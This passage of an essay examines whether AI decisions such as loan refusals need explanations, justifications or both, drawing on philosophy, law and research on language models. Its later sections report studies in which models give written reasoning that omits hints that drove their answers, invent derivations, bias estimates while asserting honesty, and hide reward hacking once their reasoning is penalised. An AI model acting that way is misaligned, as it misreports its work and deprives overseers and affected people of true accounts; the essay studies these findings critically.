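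This reply depends on a person really making the decision. If software sends the refusal without review, there is no human reasoning to assess. If an officer approves whatever the model recommends, the stated grounds played no part in the result. The problem may remain even if the officer is conscientious. An officer might have lent to Sam without the recommendation, but found the justification for refusing him persuasive. That officer has acted on a respectable reason, but race still made the difference between a loan and a refusal.

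The same condition applies to planning. The argument's defenders point out that Sam can't use the information that his race counted against him, whereas he can learn from a justification that he should keep a good credit score and a decent job. That advice helps only if the bank bases its decisions on those factors. Suppose the bank writes to the loan applicant and justifies the refusal by citing the low income, when the two defaults had more influence on the score. The applicant might find a better-paid job, apply again and be refused again.

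On challenging decisions, they hold that how a system reached its output doesn't affect whether the output meets the right standard. But an applicant who received only the letter about income would also not discover that the defaults belonged to someone else with the same name. The bank might reply that the low income was a good enough reason by itself. Its own policy, though, requires a default risk above 60% for a refusal, and without the defaults the applicant's risk might not have been that high. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, adds that people sometimes accept the facts behind a decision but dispute the reasoning, which they can do only if someone has shown it to them.

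### Whether proven reliability is enough

On a rival view, trust in an AI's output can be justified without an explanation of the output or an argument for it. Reliabilists in epistemology hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. Durán and Jongsma, as Buijsman describes their position, apply this to medical AI and hold that a doctor is justified in trusting a recommended dose of chemotherapy if the system is reliable. Besides a good test score, they require that the developers built and maintained the system by sound methods, and that expert knowledge supports the link between its inputs and outputs. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would not count as reliable, however accurate it looked, because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality.

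The ethicist Alex John London argues that doctors have often relied on treatments nobody could explain, and that patients will suffer if hospitals choose an explainable system over a more accurate one. Krishnan argues that developers can find and reduce discrimination by studying a system's results, without an explanation of how it works.

The defenders of justifiability think reliability is necessary but not sufficient. At a parole hearing, they say, nobody would be satisfied to hear that a psychiatrist is very good at predicting who will reoffend. The prisoner would want to know why she in particular was still dangerous. They also compare a system that is right 99% of the time and gives no reasons with one that is right 80% of the time and gives arguments for its answers. They think people shouldn't always follow the more accurate system when the two disagree, because the other system's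 argument might include a decisive fact that shows the more accurate one is wrong in this case.

An argument for the less accurate system's answer can outweigh the other system's better record, but it would have to be very good. Suppose there are only two possible answers, one system is right 99% of the time and the other 80%, and they make mistakes independently. The more accurate system is right and the other wrong in 0.99 × 0.20 = 19.8% of cases, and the reverse is true in 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.8%. So the more accurate system is right in about 96% of disagreements. To make the two answers equally likely, the argument would have to be about 25 times as likely to turn up when its conclusion is true as when it is false. A blood test result that the more accurate system never received might meet that standard, but a merely plausible argument would not.

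Buijsman criticises reliabilism even on the assumption that only results matter. An accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, because when the stakes are high, a person usually decides what to do with its output. Buijsman cites a 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Those without AI advice were right 55.5% of the time. Those advised by a system with 86% accuracy were right only 53.9% of the time, because they kept their first answer in 72% of the cases where the system disagreed with them. People can also rely on a system too much. In a study by Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates, and those with an 85% accurate system spent less time on the task and did worse overall than those with a 75% accurate one.

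These experiments show that people often use accurate systems badly, but they don't show that explanations would help. Buijsman concedes that counterfactuals and lists of important features brought little or no improvement in most studies, and suggests that current methods fail to give people real understanding. In a few studies, explanations designed to make the output easier to check did reduce overreliance. Those results fit the case for justifiability about as well as the case for explanation, because the benefit seems to have come from having a way to check the answer.

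Buijsman also discusses arguments for explanation that don't depend on better results. Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to informed self-advocacy, and that they need to know the rules to pursue their goals, present their case and hold someone to account afterwards. Lazar argues that explanations are necessary for the power people exercise through AI to be democratically legitimate. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) bases a demand for transparency on people's ability to shape their own lives. Publishing a system's goals, measures and performance would partly meet these demands, but Buijsman thinks it would not let people challenge the reasoning behind an individual decision.

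A defender of justifiability could answer that good reasons also let people plan and argue. This is true if the institution actually acts on those reasons. Showing that it does requires a true account of how the institution decides, though that account can leave out how the model works.

### Who answers for the decision

Baum and colleagues argue that a person who accepts a recommendation often needs an explanation to be responsible for the decision. They return to Herbert, the personnel manager, and April, the job applicant, who in this version is Black. The hiring system is biased against Black women and recommends rejecting her. Herbert follows the recommendation and has no reason to suspect the system, because a trustworthy organisation has accredited it. He knows that he is rejecting April but isn't in a position to know that he is discriminating against her. Many philosophers hold that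 people are directly responsible for an act only if they are in a position to know what they are doing under the relevant description. On this view, Herbert is responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her.

Possibly nobody is responsible for what happened to April, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Blaming the developers may not help, because many people contributed to the system, perhaps none of them could have foreseen this output, and the system may even have been the least biased anyone could build. Baum and colleagues think the gap matters because people who can expect blame have an incentive to be careful, and because April, unlike the victim of a natural disaster, should be able to hold someone to account.

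An explanation could help close the gap even if the system had no direct information about race. If Herbert learned that April's university, hobbies and postcode had been crucial, he might realise that the university was historically Black and check how the system rated otherwise similar candidates. Baum and colleagues claim only that he would have a reason to look for bias, not that he would always find it.

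They also argue that having Herbert review recommendations achieves little without explanations. If the system agrees with him, he would have made the same decision anyway. If it disagrees, he often can't tell which is right, because the system might have detected that people with April's qualifications tend to leave quickly for better jobs, or it might have a bug. Herbert could compare his track record with the system's, but the two may be equally good, and it is hard to measure how often a company has chosen the best applicant.

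Justifiable AI would solve part of this problem. If it told Herbert that people with April's qualifications often leave quickly, he could check the claim and weigh it against her strengths, whether or not it had influenced the recommendation. But if the system had marked April down because of her race, the same justification would hide the discrimination from Herbert and give him a respectable reason to reject her.

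In a 2025 paper, Schmidt and colleagues raise a similar worry about knowledge. A person who relies on an unexplained output may have a belief that is true and justified but unsafe, meaning that it could easily have been false. For example, someone who trusted the image classifier that detected snow instead of wolves would be right about a wolf standing in snow, but the classifier would probably have been wrong about the same wolf on grass. The defenders of justifiability reply that an explanation doesn't provide knowledge either unless people know what the proxies stand for. This seems right for Dave's ethnicity. But an explanation that highlighted the snow would warn people that their belief about the wolf was unsafe, while a well-written argument about the shape of the animal's muzzle would not.

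### Whether machines face a stricter standard than people

Defenders of justifiability often ask why a machine should have to reveal more than a person does. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that automated decisions are held to an unrealistically high standard because people overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. Much human decision-making depends on hunches and brain processes that nobody can report. People justify their decisions by giving practical reasons, which describe what they believed and wanted. Zerilli and colleagues think AI systems should provide explanations of this kind, and prefer these to accounts of a system's internal design.

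Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply with the example of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed and killed 189 people. The aircraft's automatic system for adjusting its angle relied heavily on a single sensor. When the sensor failed, the system pushed the nose down. In terms of beliefs and desires, the system "believed" that the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct this. That description leaves out the design flaw that allowed one faulty sensor to have disastrous effects.

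Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that the design of the brain can also matter, for example when a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily. But people can often inspect and change an algorithm's design, which they can seldom do with a brain. This control makes them more responsible for what algorithms do, so algorithms should meet a higher standard by default. Exceptions are possible if, for instance, the higher standard would rule out a powerful but opaque system that could lead to a breakthrough. The crash is a strong argument for giving engineers and investigators access to a system's design. It is much weaker evidence of what a loan applicant needs, since most applicants could do nothing with the design of the bank's model.

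In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill restates the reasoning of Zerilli and colleagues as two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if this is so, it is a mistake to worry that AI systems should be more transparent. Hill rejects the second premise, and there is good reason to doubt it, because human decision-makers may be too opaque as well. If a loan officer refuses Black applicants more often and can't say why, the bank should look into it and should not let its software do the same.

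The same demand for transparency can apply to people and machines. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* argues that an opaque decision procedure can threaten people's autonomy whether a person or an AI system carries it out. A rejected job applicant doesn't need to know what the committee members' neurons were doing, but does need a reason such as "your references were unconvincing". An adequate standard for AI would likewise require only limited access to its workings. On this view, the committee's answer must also be true, so a persuasive rationalisation would not be enough.

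### When an explanation is dispensable

An institution can sometimes make an explanation of the model unnecessary by changing the model's role. Buijsman describes a system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce the uncertainty, rather than predicting whether a patient has sepsis. Doctors then make the diagnosis from test results they understand, and can explain it without mentioning the AI. At a health insurer, a model automatically pays claims that score high enough and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI assistance. Anyone whose claim fails can ask the employee for the reasons. People whose claims succeed have little reason to ask for an explanation, but the insurer still has to check that the model isn't paying claims that should be refused.

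People also don't need an explanation if they can check the result for themselves. Readers can verify a mathematical proof without knowing how anyone thought of it, and Dave can judge whether palliative care suits his priorities. Where the stakes are very low or there is no time for a person to intervene, good test results may have to be enough. Baum and colleagues give film recommendations as an example of low stakes. They also accept that self-driving cars might be so much safer than human drivers that it would be right to leave a responsibility gap open.

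A decision is much harder to justify without an explanation of how it was reached when nobody can observe whether it was right. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so it has to look for mistaken refusals by checking the data and grounds it used. An explanation is also necessary when the standard forbids certain grounds or requires a certain procedure, when a mistake in someone's file may have caused the result, and when engineers have to repair a system that has failed.

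Institutions may resist giving explanations to protect trade secrets or stop people from gaming the system. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that these concerns justify much less secrecy than people commonly assume, because decision-makers serve society's interests imperfectly and can use secrecy strategically. The paper proposes that strong disparities between social groups, or a marked imbalance between types of error, should create a presumption in favour of more disclosure, which the institution could rebut. An example of such an imbalance is a bank that wrongly refuses good borrowers far more often than it lends to bad ones. The paper also argues that meaningful disclosure is possible even when nobody can follow the algorithm.

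The loan applicant needs an explanation, if only because the defaults may be someone else's. The bank could meet most of that need without explaining how the model works internally. It could disclose the records it used, show how the score changes when the defaults are removed, and say whether an officer was allowed to overrule the result.

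## Why one system is asked for both, and what language models deliver

If a bank discloses its records and shows how the score changes without the defaults, it has told the loan applicant how the refusal came about. The applicant may still want to know why the refusal was right, and will probably use "why" to ask both questions.

People are used to getting the explanation and the justification for a decision from the same person. A loan officer who writes "I refused because you have defaulted twice" is reporting what they considered and offering it as a good reason to refuse. Readers accept the sentence as both because they assume the officer weighed the defaults before deciding. They make much the same assumption about judges' written opinions. When software makes the decision, no person has weighed the applicant's case, so people ask the system for both.

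People harmed by an AI decision can need both an explanation and a justification. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes how the Dutch tax authorities used a black-box model to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The model was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality, and the authorities penalised the families it flagged and demanded the money back. These families needed to know what had led to the flag and what grounds the authorities had for treating it as fraud. Prajescu and Confalonieri expect explanations to help people accept even unfavourable decisions, because people will understand the reason or process behind them. But a family that learned its second nationality had raised its risk score would understand the process and have less reason to accept the result.

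In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that the right to an explanation of credit scoring should cover a legal justification as well as a technical account, because lenders can otherwise comply by supplying formulas and weights from which applicants learn little about their own situation. People may also expect more of a machine than of a person. Knoks and Slavkovik observe that we readily accept "I thought it was the right thing to do" from someone who serves a vegan lunch, but would be less ready to accept that answer from an artificial agent.

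Language models, the systems behind chatbots, seem to meet both demands at once. A SHAP sum is clearly not a defence of the refusal, but a language model given the applicant's file and the bank's lending policy can return a decision with several fluent paragraphs about it. These read like the loan officer's letter, so readers are likely to assume that they describe how the decision was actually made.

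### A report and a defence in one paragraph

Suppose the bank keeps its scoring model and has a language model write the refusal letter:

> We looked carefully at your application. Your two recent defaults and your income of 900 euros a month led to a risk score of 0.80. Borrowers in your position often fall further into debt. Because we are committed to responsible lending, we were unable to approve your loan.

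Each statement could be a report of what happened, a defence of it, or both, and the bank would need different evidence for each.

| Statement | Evidence for it as a report | Evidence for it as a defence |
|---|---|---|
| "We looked carefully" | A log showing that someone examined the file | A standard that requires careful review, and proof that the review met it |
| Defaults and income led to the score | A lower score when the bank changes those facts and runs the model again | Grounds for thinking it fair to count them against the applicant |
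| Such borrowers often fall further into debt | Proof that someone relied on this when setting the rule | Records of what happened to similar borrowers |
| "Because we are committed to responsible lending" | Minutes or emails from the people who chose the cut-off | An argument that a cut-off of 0.60 protects borrowers |

The word "because" in the last sentence causes most of the confusion. Suppose the managers chose 0.60 because a competitor used it. The sentence is then false as a report of their motive, even if responsible lending is a good reason to refuse people at that level of risk. The language model could not learn the managers' motive from the applicant's file, but it could easily produce the sentence, since refusal letters often contain similar ones.

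The bank could avoid the confusion by dividing the letter into two sections. The first would explain that the model gave a score of 0.80, that software refuses everyone above 0.60, and that the score would have been, say, 0.55 without the defaults. The second would justify the decision by saying why the bank thinks it is right to refuse people at that level of risk. The applicant can check the explanation by asking the bank to change a fact and run the model again, and can check the justification by asking whether the bank's reason would still favour refusal if the model had never used it.

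This is fairly easy when a separate model produces the score from a few inputs, but harder when a language model reads the whole file, makes the decision and writes the reasons itself.

### Whether written reasoning matches what drove the answer

Language models usually do better on hard problems if they write out intermediate steps before answering. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought, and many treat them as a record of how the model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that involve the technique. They estimate that 21.7% relied on the steps as such a record for a central part of their method or for a claim about safety. Among 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did so.

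Barez and colleagues ask that each step in a chain of thought matter to the conclusion, that the conclusion depend on the steps, and that the steps leave out no critical cause. They don't expect the chain to report every internal computation. They also want the reasoning to be sound, though they concede that a model may itself reason badly. Soundness is a standard for justifications rather than explanations, because if a model refused the loan on muddled grounds, a faithful account would have to include those grounds.

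The usual test of faithfulness is to add a cue that shouldn't matter, then check whether the answer changes and whether the written reasoning mentions the cue. Barez and colleagues describe a well-known example from 2023, in which Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts with multiple-choice options reordered so that the right one was always in the same position. The models often followed the pattern. When it pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, and the models argued for those answers in detail without mentioning the order of the options.

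In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. The researchers put a hint in the prompt, such as "the answer is C", and the models usually chose the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 39% of the time.

Language models sometimes invent the steps they write down. Barez and colleagues report an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4. Lindsey and colleagues traced which internal features had contributed to the output and found that the model had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would lead to 4. The derivation fails as a justification because its arithmetic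 is spurious, and as an explanation because the model worked in the opposite direction.

A good justification can be a false explanation. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When researchers asked how it got the answer, it described carrying digits, as children learn to do at school. That method shows that 95 is correct, but the model didn't use it.

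Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning, since any short text has to leave out most of what happens inside a model. They found that many of the chains that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness, more than half of them in some models. When models had more computation available for answering, they mentioned the hint more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. Zaman and Srivastava also found that an unmentioned hint can affect the answer through the written steps, so the steps may help produce the answer even when they omit the hint. Hint tests therefore seem to exaggerate how often written reasoning plays no part in the answer. Still, a letter to a loan applicant that omits the postcode that tipped the decision is misleading, whether it is called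 unfaithful or incomplete.

Newer models often ignore crude cues. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested three commercial models on medical questions with a position cue like Turpin's, and they chose the suggested wrong option only 1% or 2% of the time. No explanation mentioned position, but the omission was accurate because position had made almost no difference.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 on biased prompts in 1,500 trials each. The bias turned a right answer into a wrong one in 19 trials for GPT-4o and 18 for Claude. But Claude's reasoning acknowledged the bias in 75.0% of all trials and GPT-4o's in 13.0%, so two models can be about equally hard to mislead and still differ greatly in how often their reasoning acknowledges the bias. When the bias did make the answer wrong, Claude's reasoning acknowledged it in 10 of 18 trials and GPT-4o's in 4 of 19.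 These cases matter most, but there are too few of them to support much of a conclusion.

### Subtler influences

An AI agent working for a bank would also read emails, notes and database records, any of which might reveal what answer somebody wants. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues ...*, tested 15 models with this kind of material. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the prompt revealed whether the user was liberal or conservative. This cue appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool, such as an email search. It was either a plain summary of the user's views, or raw emails or browsing history from which the model had to infer them.

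Let *F* be the share of all answers that follow the user's leaning, and *V* the share of those answers whose reasoning records a decision to follow it. The share of all answers that follow the leaning with no such record is *F*(1 − *V*). If *F* stays at 0.5 and *V* drops from 0.8 to 0.3, this share rises from 0.10 to 0.35, even though the answers are no more biased.

In all 15 models, *V* was lower when the cue came from a tool and when the model had to infer the user's views. The average gap between user messages and tools ranged from 0.08 to 0.77 across models, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close it. The exact rates depend on which language model judges the texts, but a second judge confirmed the main pattern. A manager's dismissive remark in an old email could affect a loan decision in the same way and leave no trace in the stated reasons.

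The influence can also come from the model. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates that are hard to check, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. The researchers set the threshold at the median of the estimates the model gave without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet should land on the good side about half the time.

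If *p* is the share of estimates that favour the good cause, the bias is 2(*p* − 0.5). It was about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so around 90% of their estimates favoured the good cause. For GPT-5.6 it was 0.16, or 58%.

In one run, a figure below 40 million would have helped the good cause. A summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning shows estimates of 54 million, 52.6 million, 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million, with repeated assurances that the number was honest and had nothing to do with the bet. Qwen3.6, by contrast, often wrote openly that it should aim for the good side. The summary of Claude's reasoning mentions the threshold, which might make an alert reader suspicious, but anyone who believed the assurances would be wrong about what drove the estimate.

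Betley and colleagues could detect the bias only by comparing many runs, and they could not tell whether it affected any particular one. An applicant who is refused a loan has only one decision to look at. Even an expert who read all the reasoning behind it might not be able to say what caused the refusal.

Some of their other tests are closer to ordinary decisions. In one, coding agents graded texts that were all written by the same model but labelled with the names of different models. The agents gave higher scores to texts labelled with the names of more capable models, and mostly didn't mention in their reports that they had used the labels. Betley and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks, in which models assessing job candidates favoured women and Black candidates without mentioning this in their reasoning.

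Written reasoning is probably more dependable for some tasks than for others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that it tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. A long calculation may require written reasoning because the model has to write down intermediate results to use them. Refusing a loan on the basis of four facts probably doesn't, since a model could settle on "refuse" before writing anything. The paper also cites evidence that models can keep producing steps long after settling on an answer.

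### When training rewards a text for looking good

Penalising bad reasoning in order to fix it can go wrong. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published in October, describes an example from a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or "reward hack", is a way to get a high grade without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes its tests but doesn't work.

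Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the report's main figures. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features typical of hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The reasoning omitted 11.2% of the shortcuts the model took at the start of training and 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the run with the penalty as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

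Someone who saw only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. A bank could make the same mistake with its letters. If it marks down every draft that mentions a postcode, it will get letters that don't mention postcodes, whether or not the model stops using them in its decisions. Pressure on a text to look acceptable can therefore make it worse as an explanation. Google's evidence comes from one small run, so the size of the effect may be quite different elsewhere.

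Rewarding texts that people like can also make errors harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge whether answers were correct. The answers came from a model before and after standard training on human feedback. The training did not make the model more accurate, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24.1 percentage points for questions about long passages and 18.3 points for programming problems.

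Si and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked people to check factual claims. Explanations from ChatGPT helped about as much as search results and saved time, but people relied on the explanations too much when they were wrong. Giving people arguments for and against each claim reduced this overreliance, although it didn't make them clearly more accurate than search results did. A refusal letter normally gives arguments for one side only, and the decision it defends is harder to check than a factual claim because the applicant can't look up whether the bank should have lent.

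### Moral verdicts and the reasons behind them

Many justifications depend on moral reasons, so it matters whether language models can recognise such reasons and whether their verdicts depend on them. *MoReBench* (2025) tests the reasoning that models produce in response to 1,000 moral dilemmas. In one, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show they care, and the user asks whether to force it down. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about these cases, each weighted from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A language model then checks which criteria a response meets. *MoReBench* concluded that even leading models had serious gaps.

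Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reply that the comparison was unfair, because the philosophers had listed everything worth considering while the models had only answered the question. When Zhu and Lazar asked three leading models to list criteria too, the lists covered 83.6% to 89.0% of what the philosophers had included. The same models' ordinary answers had scored 68 to 72. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' rubrics broke the benchmark's rule about generality, and that rewriting those rubrics raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

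This is good evidence that models know which considerations are relevant, but weaker evidence that they reason well with them. Even Mistral 7B, a small and fairly old model, covered 85.7% of the philosophers' considerations but scored only 54.1 for its ordinary answers.

Neither result shows that a model reached its verdict because of the considerations it gives. As a check on the benchmark, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite answers to the same 30 dilemmas, and the two sets scored nearly the same, 0.53 and 0.55. A fair test of justification should give that result when both answers are defensible. But it also means a model could choose an answer for a bad reason and argue for it well without lowering its score.

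Researchers have to vary the cases to find out whether a model's verdicts depend on relevant reasons. Zhu and Lazar cite a study by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even when the case was fairly clear. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) objects that most tests point out the morally relevant facts in advance. Its own test mixes in irrelevant details and asks models to pick out what matters, say how it bears on the decision, and identify missing information. A model that could do this with the loan file would identify the applicant's illness, but not the form's layout, as relevant, and might flag the need to check whether the defaults belong to this person.

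*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 models and found that they nearly always used moral language that psychologists associate with the most mature stages of moral development, with little variation between dilemmas. In some models, the stated justification didn't match the chosen action. The paper calls this "moral ventriloquism". It suggests that training has taught models to sound morally mature, but describes its evidence for this as only correlational.

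Knoks and Slavkovik call the missing property fittingness, which means doing the right thing for a relevant reason. Suppose one model recommends a loan because the applicant's illness explains the missed payments, and another because the applicant's letter is touching. Both might give the same explanation, citing the illness, but only the first model's recommendation would be fitting. Running both models again with a change in the letter's tone might reveal the difference, which can't be seen from the explanations alone.

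On this evidence, language models are better at drafting justifications than at explaining their own decisions, so an institution that wants both from one system has to consider where the text comes from.

### Designs that aim to deliver both

In the simplest design, a language model makes the decision and its written reasoning is used as both explanation and justification. But the stated reasons may not have produced the decision, and they may be poor reasons. Barez and colleagues recommend testing the reasoning before relying on it and reporting the results alongside any claim that it is an explanation. One test is to replace a step with its opposite. If the bank changes "two recent defaults" to "no defaults" in the model's reasoning and the model still refuses, that step probably wasn't needed. This kind of test can identify an unnecessary step, but it can't reveal an influence that the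 text omits and nobody thought to look for.

Justifiable AI uses a separate model to defend the decision. The result is a justification rather than an explanation, but it needn't mislead anyone if the bank labels it honestly. Górski thinks that consumers gain more from reasons based on legal, procedural and social norms than from an account of a model's internal logic. But the reasons may be bad, because a model that has to defend every refusal will also defend the mistaken ones. The bank could reduce this risk by having the model argue for lending as well. The bank would still need a separate, tested account of what produced the score, which Górski's broad reading of the right to an explanation also requires.

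Argument-based legal systems work in the other direction, by constructing the arguments first and deriving the decision from them. Prajescu and Confalonieri favour this approach because legal conclusions are defeasible, meaning that they hold unless a stronger argument defeats them. A program can represent a past case as one rule for each side and a third rule that says which of them takes priority. For the loan applicant, the rules might be:

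- If an applicant has two recent defaults, refuse the loan.
- If an applicant has a stable job, grant the loan.
- If both rules apply, the rule about defaults takes priority.

The program finds that each of the applicant's two facts triggers a rule, applies the priority and refuses the loan. A printout of these steps is a true explanation because the steps produced the result, as in Swartout's XPLAIN. It also contains the grounds the bank has to defend. The applicant can respond with a further rule, for instance that defaults during a short illness don't count if the person has paid on time since. If the bank's past decisions support that rule, the program can add it, and the result changes.

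This design guarantees that the stated reasons produced the outcome, but not that the reasons are good. The company that hired only from one affluent neighbourhood could write its filter as a rule, and the program would apply it and print it. The facts may also be wrong, so the program would refuse someone whose file contained a namesake's defaults. Some other systems print "if–then" rules without guaranteeing that those rules produced the outcome. LORE, for example, infers its rules from how a black-box model responds to different inputs, so they are a post hoc explanation and may be wrong.

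Prajescu and Confalonieri acknowledge that translating cases into a form a program can use is difficult. Somebody has to decide whether a disputed phone bill is a "default", and that decision may settle the outcome. If the bank gives the job to a language model, an irrelevant detail in the file could influence how it classifies the bill, and its written reasoning might not mention this. The bank may still want a statistical estimate of the risk, and would have to enter the score of 0.80 as one more fact. The program could then show exactly how that score led to a refusal, but not how the scoring model arrived at it.

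## When the law examines the actual reason and when the stated one

A judge's written opinion, like a language model's account of its own answer, may leave out what actually produced the result. Courts mostly accept this. Babic and colleagues compare the review of AI decisions with US federal appeals, in which judges usually accept the trial judge's findings of fact and look for legal errors serious enough to overturn the decision. Even if they suspect that a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor is too friendly to the police, they review only the reasons in the opinion.

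Babic and colleagues also imagine a judge who must decide whether "navigable waters" in the US Clean Water Act include wetlands. The judge might argue from how wetlands connect to rivers or from what the drafters intended. A private wish to protect wetlands would not make those arguments any better or worse.

The American legal realists of the 1920s and 1930s distinguished how judges reach results from how they defend them. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, wrote in 1929 that he brooded over a case until he had a hunch about how to decide it. Jerome Frank, a lawyer who later became a judge, argued in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930) that judges tend to start with a conclusion and then look for premises to support it. If so, opinions are poor evidence of how judges decide. Richard Wasserstrom replied in *The Judicial Decision* (1961) that this describes how judges discover a result,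 and that legal rules can still determine whether the result is justified. A judge with a hunch has to check whether the law supports it, and may have to abandon it.

Górski applies the realists' distinction to credit scoring and compares a credit score to an expert witness's opinion. A Polish court may reject an expert's opinion, so it cannot justify its judgment just by saying that the expert decided the matter. Górski expects the same of a bank that relies on a credit score.

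Although appeal courts generally don't examine motives, Babic and colleagues concede that evidence of a bribe would be relevant on appeal. In other areas of law, courts hold decision-makers to the reasons they gave at the time, or try to find out the real ones.

### Reasons given at the time

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943) concerned the reorganisation of a utility company. While the Commission was considering successive plans, the company's managers bought 12,407 preferred shares, which would have become more than 10% of the new company's common stock under the plan then proposed. The Commission found no fraud or concealment, but it ruled that managers must not trade in their company's shares during a reorganisation and allowed them only what they had paid plus 4% interest. It said it was applying principles that courts had already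 established.

The Supreme Court found that courts had established no such principle. The Commission then defended its order on another ground, that its long experience of reorganisations showed the danger of letting managers trade while they controlled the timing. The Court accepted that the Commission could set stricter standards than the courts had, but refused to uphold the order on this ground because the Commission had not relied on it when issuing the order.

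An appeal court would have treated a lower court more leniently, because it affirms a correct result even if the lower court gave the wrong reason. Sending the case back for the same decision would waste time. Similarly, *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack, 2007) notes that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds Congress did not state. The Court treated the Commission differently because Congress had given the policy judgement to the Commission, and judges could not make it on the Commission's behalf.

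Under *Chenery*, judges look at the grounds an agency put on record and do not have to work out what its officials were thinking. An agency that loses can try again with better grounds. The Commission reached the same result with a new rationale and won in the U.S. Supreme Court in 1947, in *SEC v. Chenery Corp*. The managers gained nothing from their first victory, but the Commission had to take responsibility for a policy that others could then criticise.

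Suppose a US federal agency refused the loan applicant and gave only the score of 0.80 as its reason. If its lawyers later had a language model write a better defence, *Chenery* would normally prevent a court from upholding the refusal on that basis. The court could normally rely only on reasons that an official with the power to decide had adopted when making the decision.

### A contrived reason

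An agency can satisfy *Chenery* by giving a good reason when it acts, even if that reason had nothing to do with its decision. The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with such a case in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Secretary of Commerce had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department had asked for the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

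The evidence, including more than 12,000 pages of internal documents, suggested otherwise. The Secretary began working on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director didn't know why he wanted it but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director first approached the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. The Justice Department's civil rights division showed interest only after the Secretary had contacted the Attorney General, and Commerce staff contributed heavily to the letter requesting the question. The Justice Department then declined to discuss other ways of getting the data.

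The Court held by five votes to four that the stated reason seemed contrived and that the department had to reconsider. It had already found that the evidence could support the Secretary's choice, and it did not hold that adding the question was unlawful in itself. So the department lost even though the reason it gave was otherwise adequate.

The ruling is narrow. Officials often have unstated political motives, and the Court said that these alone do not invalidate a decision. Judges may look into officials' thinking only after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. Justice Thomas dissented on this point, objecting that the Court had never before rejected an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an adequate reason. He feared that political opponents would now accuse every administration of pretext. The majority answered that agencies must give reasons so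 that courts and the public can scrutinise them, and that this requirement is pointless if the reasons are not genuine.

A language model that has to defend whatever another model recommends is in much the same position as the policy director. If an official reads the defence before deciding and finds it convincing, the official can sincerely give it as a reason. If software has already made the decision and the agency sends out the defence as its only reason, the case looks more like the census case. But a challenger would have to prove that this had happened, and few people refused a benefit or a loan could obtain thousands of pages of internal records.

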